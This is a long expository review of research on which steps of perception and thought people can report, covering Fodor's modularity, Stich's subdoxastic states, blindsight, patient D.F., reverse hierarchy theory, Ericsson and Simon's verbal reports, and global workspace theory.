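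Amir and Firestone also found the cross-cultural record inconsistent. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest-dwelling peoples of India, the Urális and the Sholagas, were more susceptible to the illusion than the English, contrary to the carpentry theory. The animal experiments are strong evidence against the claim that carpentry creates the illusion, but weaker evidence against the more modest claim that surroundings affect its strength, because a bias that people share with fish could still vary with experience.

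Whatever the outcome, this dispute has little bearing on access. Someone immune to the illusion sees two equal lines, but this doesn't help them say how their visual system arrived at the lengths.

### Beliefs, desires and attention

The most direct challenge to Fodor comes from experiments in which beliefs or desires seem to change what people see. In a 2006 experiment by Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji, participants adjusted the shade of one face to match another. The Black and white faces were equally bright, but participants chose a slightly darker shade for the Black face, by about 5 levels on a scale of 256. In *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation* (2015), Stokes and Bergeron regard this as a genuine effect of belief on perception. Shading might instead have drawn participants' attention to different parts of the faces, but the effect remained when the experimenters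 used line drawings with no shading.

Sceptics such as Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reply that many experiments of this kind measure judgement or memory instead of perception. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The difference disappeared in a follow-up study when experimenters told participants to report only how far away the target looked. The effort had probably influenced what people concluded rather than what they saw. The follow-up also suggests that people can separate how a thing looks from what they think about it, but this is access to the output of vision, not to the steps before it.

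Attention complicates the dispute because people can decide what to attend to. A well-known picture looks like scattered black patches until someone mentions that it shows a Dalmatian, and then the dog may become visible. Quilty-Dunn argues that no effect of attention, including this one, violates encapsulation, which concerns what stored information a process can retrieve. Knowing about the Dalmatian leads the viewer to attend to certain places and features, and attention strengthens the signals from them. The process that works out shapes then uses these stronger signals without retrieving the belief that there is a dog.

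E. J. Green, in a published comment, doubts that indirect influences always leave encapsulation intact. If thought and perception used different codes, and a translator could pass any belief on to perception, every influence of thought on perception would be indirect. Quilty-Dunn's argument seems to imply that perception would then be encapsulated, even though it could use anything the person believed. Wu objects that attention may not be a separate intermediary, so a person's intention may influence visual processing directly. Wu points out that nobody has found a brain mechanism that works like the spotlight to which researchers often compare attention, one that the mind directs at part of a scene.

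Green's example shows that a process isn't encapsulated merely because outside information reaches it indirectly. The amount of information that gets through also matters, and attention seems to let through rather little. As Quilty-Dunn notes, a viewer may associate Dalmatians with firefighters, but attention alone will not make the viewer see a fire station among the patches. Clarke (2020) goes further and argues that beliefs could influence perception even if perceptual modules are encapsulated.

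In the Dalmatian picture, attention determines whether the viewer sees the dog, and so whether they can report it. But a viewer who has just found the dog still cannot say how their visual system grouped the patches into a body and legs.

Quilty-Dunn also describes information that people could not report for a reason unrelated to either limit. The visual system works out the shape of a shaded surface as if light came from above and slightly to the left. It may store this assumption as a representation, or it may operate in a way that fits the assumption without representing it. If there is no representation, a report has nothing to draw on, and people's inability to state the assumption would not be evidence that anything blocks their access.

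### Stich's subdoxastic states

Five years before Fodor's book, Stich asked what separates beliefs from the hidden states that help produce them, which he called *subdoxastic*. He proposed that beliefs have two features these states lack. The first is access to consciousness, which means that people can normally say what they believe when asked. The second is *inferential integration*, which means that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

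Stich's main example was grammar. People with no training can learn from a few examples to label sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", and they then judge new sentences quite consistently, but they cannot say how they know. Stich assumed, for the sake of argument, that their language system stores a set of grammatical rules, including a rule *r*. This stored rule leads to judgements about sentences and to little else. A hearer might come to believe, for example, that if *r* is true, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believed *r* would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The hearer would not, even though *r* is stored in their own head and they rely on it whenever they listen to speech.

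Inferential isolation differs from encapsulation because it restricts information in both directions. Few beliefs, if any, can produce a subdoxastic state, and this limit on what enters resembles encapsulation. A subdoxastic state can also lead to only a few beliefs, which limits what leaves the process. This second limit makes the absence of report unsurprising, because deliberate report draws on general reasoning, and a rule that cannot reach general reasoning cannot reach deliberate report. But this explains one limit on what leaves a process by another, and does not show that a limit on what enters plays any part.

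Isolation and inaccessibility do not match perfectly even in Stich's own examples. In an experiment by Eckhard Hess, men saw two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. They regularly found her more attractive in the retouched one but could not say why. Stich admitted that some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, so the information was not clearly inaccessible. He still denied that they already believed the pupils were larger, because the information was isolated from their other beliefs. A man who also noticed that her earlobes were larger in one photograph would not have concluded that several of her features were larger in it. Stich thought that asking about the pupils would create a new belief, perhaps with the help of the subdoxastic state, rather than uncover an existing one.

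The philosopher Gilbert Harman had defended a view that would remove the distinction. He held that perceivers infer how far away things are from cues such as overlap and texture, that these inferences begin with the stimulation of the retina, and that any premise of an inference is a belief, so even retinal stimulation is a belief. Stich accepted that inference might begin at the retina but rejected the assumption that only beliefs can be premises. Calling all these states beliefs would not remove the difference between information that a person can combine with everything else they know and information they cannot. Harman's proposal also makes it hard to say what the perceiver believes, since most people know nothing about their retinas.

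### When access and integration come apart

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, which shares its title with Stich's paper, Smithies (2019) argues that access to consciousness alone makes a state a belief. Smithies adapts the Chomsky example to separate the two marks. In one version, a person would judge that *r* is true if they considered it, and believes that if *r* is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but has no tendency to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational and holds that only beliefs are subject to standards of rationality. Smithies therefore concludes that the person must believe *r* even though the state is isolated.

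In the other version, the person would not judge that *r* is true, because their representation of it is inaccessible. The representation is still integrated with their beliefs, and they infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational too, because the person draws the conclusion without being disposed to accept the premise. The inaccessible representation does not commit them to the inference, so it is not a belief, even if it combines well with other states.

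Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, replies that these descriptions leave out too much. When *r* is accessible but isolated, something such as brain damage might be blocking an inference the person would otherwise make, in which case the state would still be integrated in the relevant sense. Malmgren explains an example from Smithies's book, the Capgras delusion, in the same way. Patients with this delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse but tend not to draw the conclusions one would expect. If the isolation is instead part of the mind's normal design, it is much less clear that the person is irrational. Malmgren finds it implausible that rationality requires an inference people could not make without substantially reorganising their minds.

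Malmgren also notes that Smithies needs only imaginable examples, whereas Stich can be read as describing how minds actually work. Smithies's examples therefore confirm that access and integration are different properties, but not that any actual person has a state like those described. Malmgren does think that some real mental states are inaccessible yet well integrated with a person's attitudes. The unnoticed premise in the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues is a possible example, at least while it contributes to the conclusion. This doesn't settle whether such a state can also be a person's reason for what they conclude.

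### Why the two limits might occur together

Stich ended by asking why conscious access and integration usually go together. He guessed that it was no accident, but acknowledged that he was not aware of any premises from which he might have inferred this.

Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, suggests that both limits have a common cause. Butterfill proposes that modules and general reasoning are different kinds of process, and so use different kinds of representation. Information can pass between them only where an interface coordinates the two, and such interfaces are difficult to establish. This would explain why a module has trouble using a person's beliefs and why the person has trouble reaching the module's inner steps, so neither limit would explain the other. The proposal allows for exceptions, since an interface must at least carry the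 module's output. But it does not predict which earlier steps will have an interface, so it cannot by itself explain why listeners can repeat the words of a sentence but cannot state its grammatical rules.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains inaccessibility without encapsulation. His looser modules can use information from outside, but on his account their inner workings are hidden because evolution must be able to change one part of the mind without disturbing the others. Software engineers similarly let other programs depend on a program's output but not on its internal details, so that they can rewrite those details later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a monitoring system might work the same way whatever the details of the process it monitored, in which case access would not prevent change.

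Training might help decide between these explanations. If Butterfill is right and the interfaces carry information both ways, then when people learn to report an inner step, their beliefs should also influence it more easily. Carruthers's explanation gives no reason to expect this. The listeners whom Carney and colleagues trained to hear differences within a single consonant would be suitable participants, but that experiment tested only how well they could tell the sounds apart.

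## Vision: which levels of processing people can report

Researchers know the order of the steps in vision better than in speech perception, so they can ask whether people have access to each stage in turn. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex at the back of the head, in the *primary visual cortex*, or V1. Each neuron there responds to a small patch of the scene, and most respond best to edges of a particular tilt. Later areas combine these local features into contours and surfaces. Near the end of the sequence, in the temporal lobe, some neurons respond to a shape from almost any angle.

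Someone looking at a mug can say that it is blue and that its handle points left as easily as they can name it. If access ran strictly from the top down, as Fodor proposed, the name should be easiest to report and the handle's position harder. But people do seem to lose access at the lowest levels of processing. Many V1 neurons respond mainly to one eye, yet viewers shown a pattern in only one eye cannot tell which eye it was. Blake, Tadin and colleagues (2006), in *Strength of early visual adaptation depends on visual awareness*, give this as a clear example of V1 activity outside awareness.

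### A tilt that viewers cannot report

Tilt is a harder case, because people can normally report the tilt of a line easily. In 1996 Sheng He, Patrick Cavanagh and James Intriligator studied a situation in which people can't. They showed viewers *gratings*, patches of parallel stripes, well away from where the viewers were looking. Viewers could report the tilt of a grating on its own, but not when similar gratings were close beside it. This effect, called *crowding*, also makes it hard to read a letter in the middle of a word from the corner of one's eye.

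To test whether the visual system had registered the tilt, He and colleagues used *adaptation*. After people look at a grating for a while, they need more contrast to detect a faint grating of the same tilt, but the effect is much smaller for a grating at right angles. The visual system must therefore have registered which way the stripes ran, and researchers attribute this effect largely to V1. Viewers adapted to a grating either alone or within a row of five, then tried to detect faint gratings of the same or the perpendicular tilt. The row made the tilt impossible to report, but adaptation to that tilt was about as strong as when the grating appeared alone.

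Sheng He and colleagues concluded that crowding happens after V1, when attention is too coarse to pick out one grating from its neighbours. Their evidence was that viewers suffered less from crowding in the lower half of the visual field than in the upper half, and were also better there at an attention task, tracking two of nine moving discs for five seconds. V1 has no matching difference between the two halves.

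Blake and colleagues suspected that the adapting gratings had been too strong. Adaptation grows with contrast but levels off, so at high contrast even a much weaker signal in V1 could produce the full effect. They repeated the experiment at several contrasts with four observers, who saw the grating 25 degrees from where they were looking. At high contrast the neighbouring gratings did not affect adaptation, as He and colleagues had found. At lower contrasts they weakened it substantially, and more so where they impaired judgements of tilt more. Crowding therefore seems to reduce the signal in V1 or earlier, instead of leaving it intact for a later filter to block.

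The title of Blake and colleagues' paper attributes the weakened adaptation to a lack of awareness, but a later experiment makes this doubtful. In *Crowding by Invisible Flankers*, Ho and Cheung (2011) showed rapidly changing patterns to one eye, which kept viewers from seeing either the adapting grating or its neighbours, which were shown to the other eye. The neighbours still weakened adaptation. They can't have done this by removing the grating from awareness, since it was already invisible. The location of the effect is also disputed. Ho and Cheung describe brain scans by Bi and colleagues in which crowding affected responses to tilt in the second and third visual areas but not in V1.

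A grating whose tilt viewers cannot report still produces an aftereffect specific to that tilt, and at high contrast the effect is as strong as for a grating whose tilt they can report. But this adaptation is limited evidence that viewers have access to the tilt. It probably occurs because the neurons that registered the tilt become less responsive, which does not require any other process to use the information. The experiment shows that the visual system registers the tilt and that this affects later vision, but not that viewers could use the tilt to choose an action or form a belief.

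A crowded grating may still contribute to something the viewer can report, even though the viewer cannot report the grating's own tilt. Ho and Cheung cite work by Parkes and colleagues in which the visual system averaged the tilt of a crowded grating with those of its neighbours. Blake and colleagues' observers sometimes named the tilt correctly by working it out from the overall texture of the display, but said that they had not seen it.

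### Blindsight

People who lose part of V1 report being blind in the corresponding part of the visual field. The most extensively studied of them, G.Y., lost nearly all of V1 in the left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight. G.Y. reports having lost all vision to the right, and as a boy used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet when experimenters present something on that side and insist on a guess, G.Y. is often correct, and can be almost perfect at guessing the direction of a moving stimulus. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who studied a similar patient in the 1970s, called the condition *blindsight*.

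Most researchers think blindsight shows that visual information can guide a deliberate choice without any awareness. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that the patients have faint and unusual visual experiences but hesitate to call them seeing. To answer "Did you see anything?", a person has to decide how strong an impression must be to count, and someone with a strict standard will say no to every weak one. If the experimenter instead asks which of two intervals contained a flash, the person can choose the stronger impression without needing a standard. A strict standard could therefore explain why patients deny seeing something but still choose correctly. Phillips and Block call this the "problem of the criterion". In a comment on one group of patients, Phillips (2019) also argues that yes-or-no questions miss some residual vision that graded scales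 detect.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply by citing an experiment that Persaud and colleagues (2011) ran on G.Y. The experimenters used weaker stimuli on G.Y.'s good side, so that G.Y. was equally accurate on both sides. G.Y. reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. General caution does not easily explain this difference, because G.Y. was just as willing to bet money on answers about the blind side. Those bets did not track which answers were correct as well as bets on the good side did, so G.Y. apparently knew that the blind-side guesses tended to be right but was worse at telling which ones were.

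Phillips could respond that G.Y. applied a stricter standard to the blind side, where the experiences may not have seemed visual. Michel and Lau doubt that a stricter standard would change his reports of awareness without also changing his bets. They also question the evidence from graded scales. In one study that Phillips cites, a patient reported some awareness on more than half of the trials but performed at chance in four of the five tasks, so whatever the patient was aware of did not supply the information needed for those four tasks.

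Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. This makes it hard to defend the general claim that blindsight involves no experience. The evidence from G.Y. does support a large gap between accuracy and acknowledged awareness, which, unlike the stronger claim, can be established without settling what G.Y. experiences.

When G.Y. correctly says that a spot moved up, information about its direction has influenced the answer. In this limited sense G.Y. can report the direction, but only when someone demands an answer, and without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Fodor's test of explicit report does not settle whether a correct guess counts as an explicit report.

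Blindsight is also a poor guide to the steps of normal vision. G.Y. has lost most of V1 on one side, so signals from his blind field presumably reach the rest of the brain by other routes. He may have difficulty reporting this information because it bypassed the normal sequence. His difficulty therefore doesn't show that a healthy viewer lacks access to any particular stage.

### Posting a card through a slot

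Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the visual areas on the underside of patient D.F.'s brain, leaving D.F. unable to recognise objects by their shape. The Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision* describes a task with a slot that experimenters could set at various angles. D.F. could not say what the angle was or turn a hand-held card to match it. But when D.F. reached out to post the card through the slot, D.F.'s wrist rotated to the correct angle on the way. D.F. also could not judge the width of objects, but opened the fingers by the right amount before touching an object.

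In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) proposed that the brain processes the same properties of objects separately for perception and for skilled movement. Schenk and Hesse (2017) describe the resulting theory, in which each job has its own pathway. The *ventral stream*, which runs towards the temporal lobe, supports perception, and the *dorsal stream*, which runs towards the top of the head, guides action. D.F.'s injury mainly affected the ventral stream.

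The two jobs make different demands. Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor (1994) point out that guiding the hand requires information about an object's position relative to the body and its orientation. Both can change from moment to moment, so it is efficient to compute them when the movement begins instead of storing them. Consistent with this, D.F.'s grip no longer matched the width of an object when D.F. had to wait two seconds after seeing it and then pretend to pick it up. The information that guided D.F.'s hand did not seem to last, but forgetting cannot fully explain why D.F. could not report an object's width, because D.F. could not report it even when the object was in full view.

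A later experiment gave reason to doubt that vision alone had guided the grasp. In the original tasks, D.F. touched the object at the end of every reach and could have used its feel to correct the next reach. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF when haptic feedback is withdrawn*, removed this feedback by having D.F. reach for objects that were not where they appeared to be. D.F.'s grasps were then no more accurate than the judgements of size.

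Robert Whitwell and colleagues replied in 2014 with a version of the experiment in which the object looked wider or narrower from trial to trial but always felt the same. D.F. could no longer use touch to learn how wide the next object was, but D.F.'s fingers still opened by the right amount. Whitwell and colleagues argued that reaching for something and closing the hand on nothing is more like miming than grasping, and that miming depends on the perception D.F. has lost. D.F. may need to touch something for the normal grasping process to operate, but touch doesn't seem to supply the width. The claim that D.F. uses visual information about shape without being able to describe it has therefore held up fairly well.

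This complicates Fodor's rule. If the two-pathway theory is right, the angle that guides D.F.'s wrist is close to the final output of a separate process that controls the hand, rather than an early step towards seeing the slot. A process's final output is not always reportable, because it may go somewhere other than speech.

### Grasping in a size illusion

D.F. is one patient, and brain damage may have changed how her remaining pathways work. Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale (1995) looked for the same separation in healthy people, using a size illusion. A disc surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. Participants picked up thin discs from the middle of such displays while a camera system recorded how far their fingers opened as they reached. The illusion affected this opening less than their judgements of size. Many researchers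 concluded that the hand uses an accurate measurement of size that the viewer cannot access.

Volker Franz and colleagues (2000) found that the judging and grasping tasks were not matched. Participants judged the discs by comparing two at once, each in its own ring of circles, but had to attend to only one disc to grasp it. The illusion is stronger when people compare two affected discs directly. When Franz and colleagues asked people to judge one disc at a time, the illusion affected judgement and grasping about equally.

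Defenders of the original conclusion suggested that the fingers might be avoiding the surrounding circles as obstacles, which could look like an effect of the illusion. Karl Kopiske and colleagues (2016) tested this with 144 participants in four laboratories. They found that the illusion does affect grasping and that avoiding obstacles does not explain the effect. The original experiment therefore no longer provides good evidence that healthy people's grasp is guided by a size they cannot report. This does not weaken the evidence from D.F., who can post a card through a slot even though she cannot judge its angle at all.

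### Access that begins at the top

In 2002 Shaul Hochstein and Merav Ahissar proposed *reverse hierarchy theory*, which separates the order in which the brain processes an image from the order in which the viewer becomes aware of it. Processing runs upwards from V1, quickly and without awareness. The viewer first becomes aware of the output of the highest areas, such as the presence of a mug on a table. Attention then works back down through connections from higher to lower areas and makes details available, such as the exact slant of the handle. Hochstein and Ahissar called the initial awareness "vision at a glance" and the later awareness of detail "vision with scrutiny".

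Kimchi (2003), in *Relative Dominance of Holistic and Component Properties in the Perceptual Organization*, describes an older dispute among psychologists about whether perception starts from simple features and assembles them, or starts from the whole. Hochstein and Ahissar's theory offers a possible resolution, in which processing starts from the features while awareness starts from the whole.

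Reverse hierarchy theory resembles Fodor's claim that lower levels are harder to access, but it implies that access changes differently over time. Listeners soon lose the wording of a sentence, but Hochstein and Ahissar predict that viewers will gain detail as they keep looking. The two patterns are compatible because viewers can look again at a mug that stays in view, while a spoken sentence is gone once it ends.

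Hochstein and Ahissar drew much of their evidence from training. People who practised an easy visual search also improved at new positions and tilts, while those who practised a hard one improved mainly at the positions and tilts they had practised. Neurons in higher areas respond to larger parts of the scene, so this fits the idea that easy tasks rely on high levels and hard tasks require lower ones. In independent work on how people pick out a patch of texture from its background, Yeshurun and Carrasco (2000) connected the way attention sharpens vision with processing in V1. Sharper processing in V1 need not mean that viewers can report what V1 contains, however, since later areas would also receive a better signal.

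An experiment on visual search fits the theory less well. Zhaoping and Guyader (2007), in *Interference with Bottom-Up Feature Detection by Higher-Level Object Recognition*, showed people 660 small figures, each made of two crossed bars. One figure, the target, contained a bar with a unique tilt, and people had to say whether it was in the left or right half of the display. In the difficult version, the target was a rotated or reflected version of the other figures. People's gaze reached the target about as quickly as in an easier version, but people took a second or two longer to press the button. They often looked straight at the target, moved on and later came back.

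Zhaoping and Guyader then covered the figures at a set time after the eyes had reached the target. People located the target more accurately when the figures were covered immediately than when they had time to inspect it. Some said they thought they had found the target, but it disappeared when they looked again. Zhaoping and Guyader propose that V1 detected the unique tilt and drew the eyes to it, and that the object recognition process then classified the figure as the same as its neighbours. After a few hundred practice trials, people largely overcame the problem, and some said they had learned to trust their instincts.

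If people access high-level processing first and reach detail through scrutiny, a closer look should have helped. Instead, the low-level difference guided their answers first, and recognising the object interfered. Hochstein and Ahissar have a possible reply, because they think high-level areas that cover much of the scene make a unique item stand out. Also, people reported the target's location, not the tilt of its bar. The result counts strongly against the theory only if V1 detects the unique tilt, as Zhaoping and Guyader believe.

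### Consciousness at an intermediate level

The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed in 1987 that people are conscious of an intermediate level of perception, not of its first or last stages. He built on the work of David Marr, who had divided vision into roughly three levels. The lowest records edges and changes in brightness. The middle one represents surfaces, with their distance and slant relative to the viewer. The highest represents an object's three-dimensional shape independently of the viewpoint. People see a mug as a solid object viewed from one side, which matches the middle level, rather than as a scatter of edges or a shape seen from no particular angle.

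Jackendoff made a similar argument about language. People who talk to themselves silently seem to hear the sounds of words, which lie between the raw acoustic signal and the meaning. Jesse Prinz later developed the proposal, arguing that an intermediate representation becomes conscious when attention makes it available to working memory, the short-term store people use to keep information in mind.

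This theory of consciousness does not translate directly into a theory of report. People can name a mug at least as easily as they can describe its visible side, although the category "mug" belongs to a high level of processing. Jackendoff and Prinz can explain this if viewers apply the concept to what they see but the concept is not part of how the mug looks. If so, people can report a level that is not conscious in Jackendoff and Prinz's sense. Fodor's rule could then be correct about what people find easiest to say even if it is wrong about what they experience.

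Some brain injuries fit the intermediate-level view. In 1971 Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described a physician who could copy drawings well enough for other people to recognise them, but could not say what they showed. He seems to have kept a detailed view of the drawing while losing the ability to identify it. The main difficulty is that recognising a thing sometimes appears to change how it looks, as when the scattered patches come to look like a Dalmatian. Prinz can reply that recognising the dog sends back signals that alter the intermediate level. But this reply could explain almost any effect of recognition on appearance, so it needs support from a separate measurement of that level.

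### Evidence that could separate the two theories

Hochstein and Ahissar predict that at some very short exposure, people should be able to say that a picture showed a dog but not which way the dog was facing. Jackendoff and Prinz hold that anyone who consciously sees a dog sees it from some angle. On their view, a person who could name the animal but had no idea which way it was facing should feel that they were guessing, or that they knew without having seen it.

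Existing experiments come close to this test but do not settle the question. Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher (2005) flashed pictures very briefly and found that people could name an object's general category as soon as they could tell that there was an object at all. But Michael Mack and colleagues (2008) found that when the pictures were upside down or degraded, people could detect an object before they could categorise it. A decisive experiment would ask people on the same trial about the object's category, the direction of view, and how clearly they had seen the picture.

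The theories also differ about how far down the visual system attention can reach. Hochstein and Ahissar allow it to return to the lowest areas of the cortex, whereas Jackendoff and Prinz would expect it to stop at a representation of surfaces. People's inability to say which eye saw a pattern is some evidence against the idea that attention can retrieve anything V1 contains. It doesn't refute Hochstein and Ahissar's theory, because the connections back to V1 might carry information about tilt and position but not about which eye saw the pattern.

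Tilt cannot show which level people report, because V1 and later areas both represent it and a correct report could come from either. A better test would use a property whose early and late values differ. Perdreau and Cavanagh gave artists such a task, and the artists apparently looked carefully but did not recover the early, uncorrected values. This favours the intermediate-level view, at least for size and brightness, but the experimenters did not record from V1, so they could not confirm that it still represented those values.

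## How information reaches report: working memory and the global workspace

Before a viewer can report the tilt of a line, the information must reach the processes that produce speech. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed that it gets there through working memory, and they used this idea to predict which steps of a task people can describe. In 1988 Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes the same information available to speech and many other processes at once.

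### Reporting from working memory

Psychologists in the 1970s accepted a participant's "yes" or "no" as data, but many distrusted the participant's description of how they had reached that answer. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that both are behaviour and both need explaining. A psychologist who records what people say needs a theory of how they come to say it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rough theory of the balance.

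In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can directly report only what is in working memory. Working memory holds what they have recently attended to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, and new items tend to displace old ones. Some items pass into long-term memory, and people may be able to retrieve them later. People cannot report a step that never entered working memory.

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might hold in mind the 7, the carried 3, the first product of 315 and finally 765, and could mention any of these if asked at the right time. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 from long-term memory and cannot say how, because only the result of the retrieval enters working memory. For the same reason, people asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name can say only that it came to them. Ericsson and Simon thought that the finest steps people could report last a second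 or two, whereas recognising a familiar pattern may take less than a tenth of a second.

The model implies that practice can make a step unreportable. Ericsson and Simon compared a practised skill to a compiled computer program. A compiled program runs perhaps ten times faster than one interpreted line by line, but it no longer stores its intermediate results where other processes can read them. In a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same order. Under that rule, "bread" becomes "dabre", which could also be rearranged as "beard". When an anagram had several solutions, people chose the one that fitted the rule but did not report noticing it. They did notice more complicated rules, which presumably made them work through the letters deliberately.

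Fodor's claim that people have better access to later levels of processing doesn't predict this change, since the order of the steps could be the same for a beginner and an expert. Practice can also have the opposite effect, as it did for the listeners who learned to hear differences within a consonant. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the effect depends on whether practice teaches people to attend to a detail or to manage without attending to it.

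### Thinking aloud and explaining oneself

When people are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer. Ericsson and Simon therefore thought the wording of the request crucial. A person who answers "yes" when asked whether they used a subgoal might be guessing from what people usually do. If they name a particular subgoal, and it fits other evidence about how they solved the problem, they are more likely to be remembering it. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" are especially risky, because people may answer them by constructing a theory of their own behaviour.

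Ericsson and Simon also predicted that *thinking aloud*, in which people say whatever is already passing through their minds, would slow them down a little but not otherwise change their performance. Explaining what they are doing should change it, because they have to produce information that the task does not require. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested this by combining 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of –0.03), whereas people who described or explained their thoughts did better than those who stayed silent. Every kind of reporting tended to make the tasks take longer.

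The result supports the distinction between voicing a thought and explaining it, although an average effect near zero could hide tasks in which thinking aloud lowers performance. Some later experiments have found such tasks, and the effect is most likely when a task already fills working memory. The analysis also measured only performance, and someone could think aloud without losing accuracy and still leave out most of what determined the answer.

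Checking whether reports are accurate requires an independent record of the steps. Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015), in *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search*, obtained one by tracking people's eyes as they looked for a red T among green Ts and red and green Ls. Each display had 4, 12 or 20 letters. After answering, participants saw the display again and clicked wherever they thought they had looked. Each display appeared twice, several trials apart, because people tend to search the same display differently the second time. If participants were only describing a sensible way to search the display, their clicks would depend on the display rather than on the eye movements they had just made.

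Marti and colleagues analysed data from eleven participants, who correctly reported some of their eye movements, missed others and reported a few they had not made. They suggest that the reports of movements that did not happen could reflect shifts of attention that the eyes did not follow. If so, these reports accurately described a different inner step, but the eye tracker could not confirm this. The encyclopedia entry *Introspection* (Sackur, 2026) counts this experiment, along with silently rehearsing something in memory, among the evidence that people can introspect some intermediate sub-processes. These sub-processes are steps in a slow, deliberate task, where Ericsson and Simon expected access to be best.

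### The global workspace

Ericsson and Simon assumed that speech can draw on working memory but not, for instance, on the stages of recognising a face. Global workspace theory tries to explain why. Baars began from the idea that the brain contains many specialised processes, for jobs such as vision and movement, which run quickly and at the same time. Each can work alone, but a new task may need several to cooperate. In Baars's proposal, they do this through a *global workspace*, a limited store whose contents are available to all of them.

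Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the theory as it applies to the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a workspace-like structure in a language model. Many pieces of information compete for the workspace, and attention helps to select one. The workspace then *broadcasts* it so that any receiving process can use it. These processes include the ones that produce speech, which is why people can talk about what the workspace contains. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that the workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres connecting distant parts of the cortex. These neurons are found throughout the cortex but are densest in areas that include the *prefrontal cortex*, at the front of the brain.

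Experimenters can test the theory's predictions about timing without relying on what people say. A word shown too briefly to see should produce activity in the visual and language areas that soon fades. If the word is strong enough to enter the workspace, activity should suddenly increase about a quarter of a second after the word appears and spread across the brain, with the connected areas keeping one another active. Dehaene and Naccache call this *ignition*. A stimulus at the threshold should produce ignition on some trials and not on others, with few responses in between.

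Recordings from inside the brain fit much of this description. Raphaël Gaillard and colleagues recorded from electrodes in ten patients while words flashed on a screen, in an experiment listed in *Publications of year 2009* by Unicog, Dehaene's laboratory. On some trials another image *masked* the word, preventing the patient from seeing it. Masked words still produced activity in several areas of the cortex, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but activity in distant areas was not coordinated. Visible words produced lasting activity, particularly in the prefrontal cortex, and stronger coordination between distant areas. Because the mask changed the stimulus as well as the patient's awareness of it, the comparison alone cannot show that every difference is related to awareness. Experiments at the threshold of awareness avoid this problem because the stimulus is the same on every trial.

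### Why a step that is not broadcast stays unreportable

If speech receives information only through the workspace, people cannot report a step that stays within a specialised process. The step may still affect other processes it connects to directly, as the signal about a coming eye movement affects vision. On this account, people can lack access to a step even when encapsulation fails, because information can pass to one other process without becoming available to all of them.

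A representation can fail to reach the workspace for several reasons. It may be too weak, like a masked word. It may be strong enough but lose the competition for access, as when people counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In 2006, Dehaene and colleagues called this kind of information *preconscious*, because it would enter the workspace if the person attended to it. Finally, the process that produces the representation may have no suitable connection to the workspace, and then more attention will not help. The difference in when a sound reaches each ear may be an example. The theory does not predict from first principles which representations have such connections, so researchers have to test each case.

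When the brain broadcasts a result, it does not also broadcast how it reached that result. Dehaene and Naccache treat *self-monitoring*, a system's ability to represent its own states and reasoning, as a separate requirement from broadcast. On this view, people could correctly report what they chose but be mistaken about why they chose it.

Like Fodor's claim about outputs, testing this claim requires a measure that does not rely on reports. One such measure is ignition, and another is performance on tasks in which one process has to pass its result to another, since the workspace's main function is supposed to be moving information around flexibly.

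### Passing on an intermediate result

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, gave people one of the simplest tasks that have an intermediate result. Participants saw a digit, added two to it or subtracted two from it, and judged whether the answer was larger or smaller than five. If the digit is 4 and the instruction is to add, the intermediate result is 6 and the correct response is "larger". Comparing the original 4 with five would give the opposite answer.

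Sackur and Dehaene ran four experiments, using measures that included response times, the effects of a preceding stimulus, and responses made on cue. They found that the two operations took place roughly in order, but that the comparison seemed to start before the addition had finished, unlike in a simple computer program. The comparison first used the digit on the screen and only later the result of the addition. With a 4 on the screen, people therefore began by favouring "smaller" and corrected themselves once the 6 became available.

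This suggests that one operation does not automatically receive the result of another. The digit reaches the comparison process without effort, but passing on the sum takes time and control. Sackur and Dehaene propose that this step depends on conscious processing. In their last experiment, the digit was invisible and people had to guess. They did better than chance on each operation alone, but not on the two in sequence.

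A simpler explanation for that failure is that guesses about an invisible digit are often wrong, and errors accumulate when one guess depends on another. If two yes-or-no steps are each correct 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer will be correct only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6, plus 0.4 × 0.4 for the times when two errors cancel). An experiment could easily miss such a small advantage over chance. This problem does not affect the evidence that the comparison begins with the wrong number, because that evidence comes from digits people could see.

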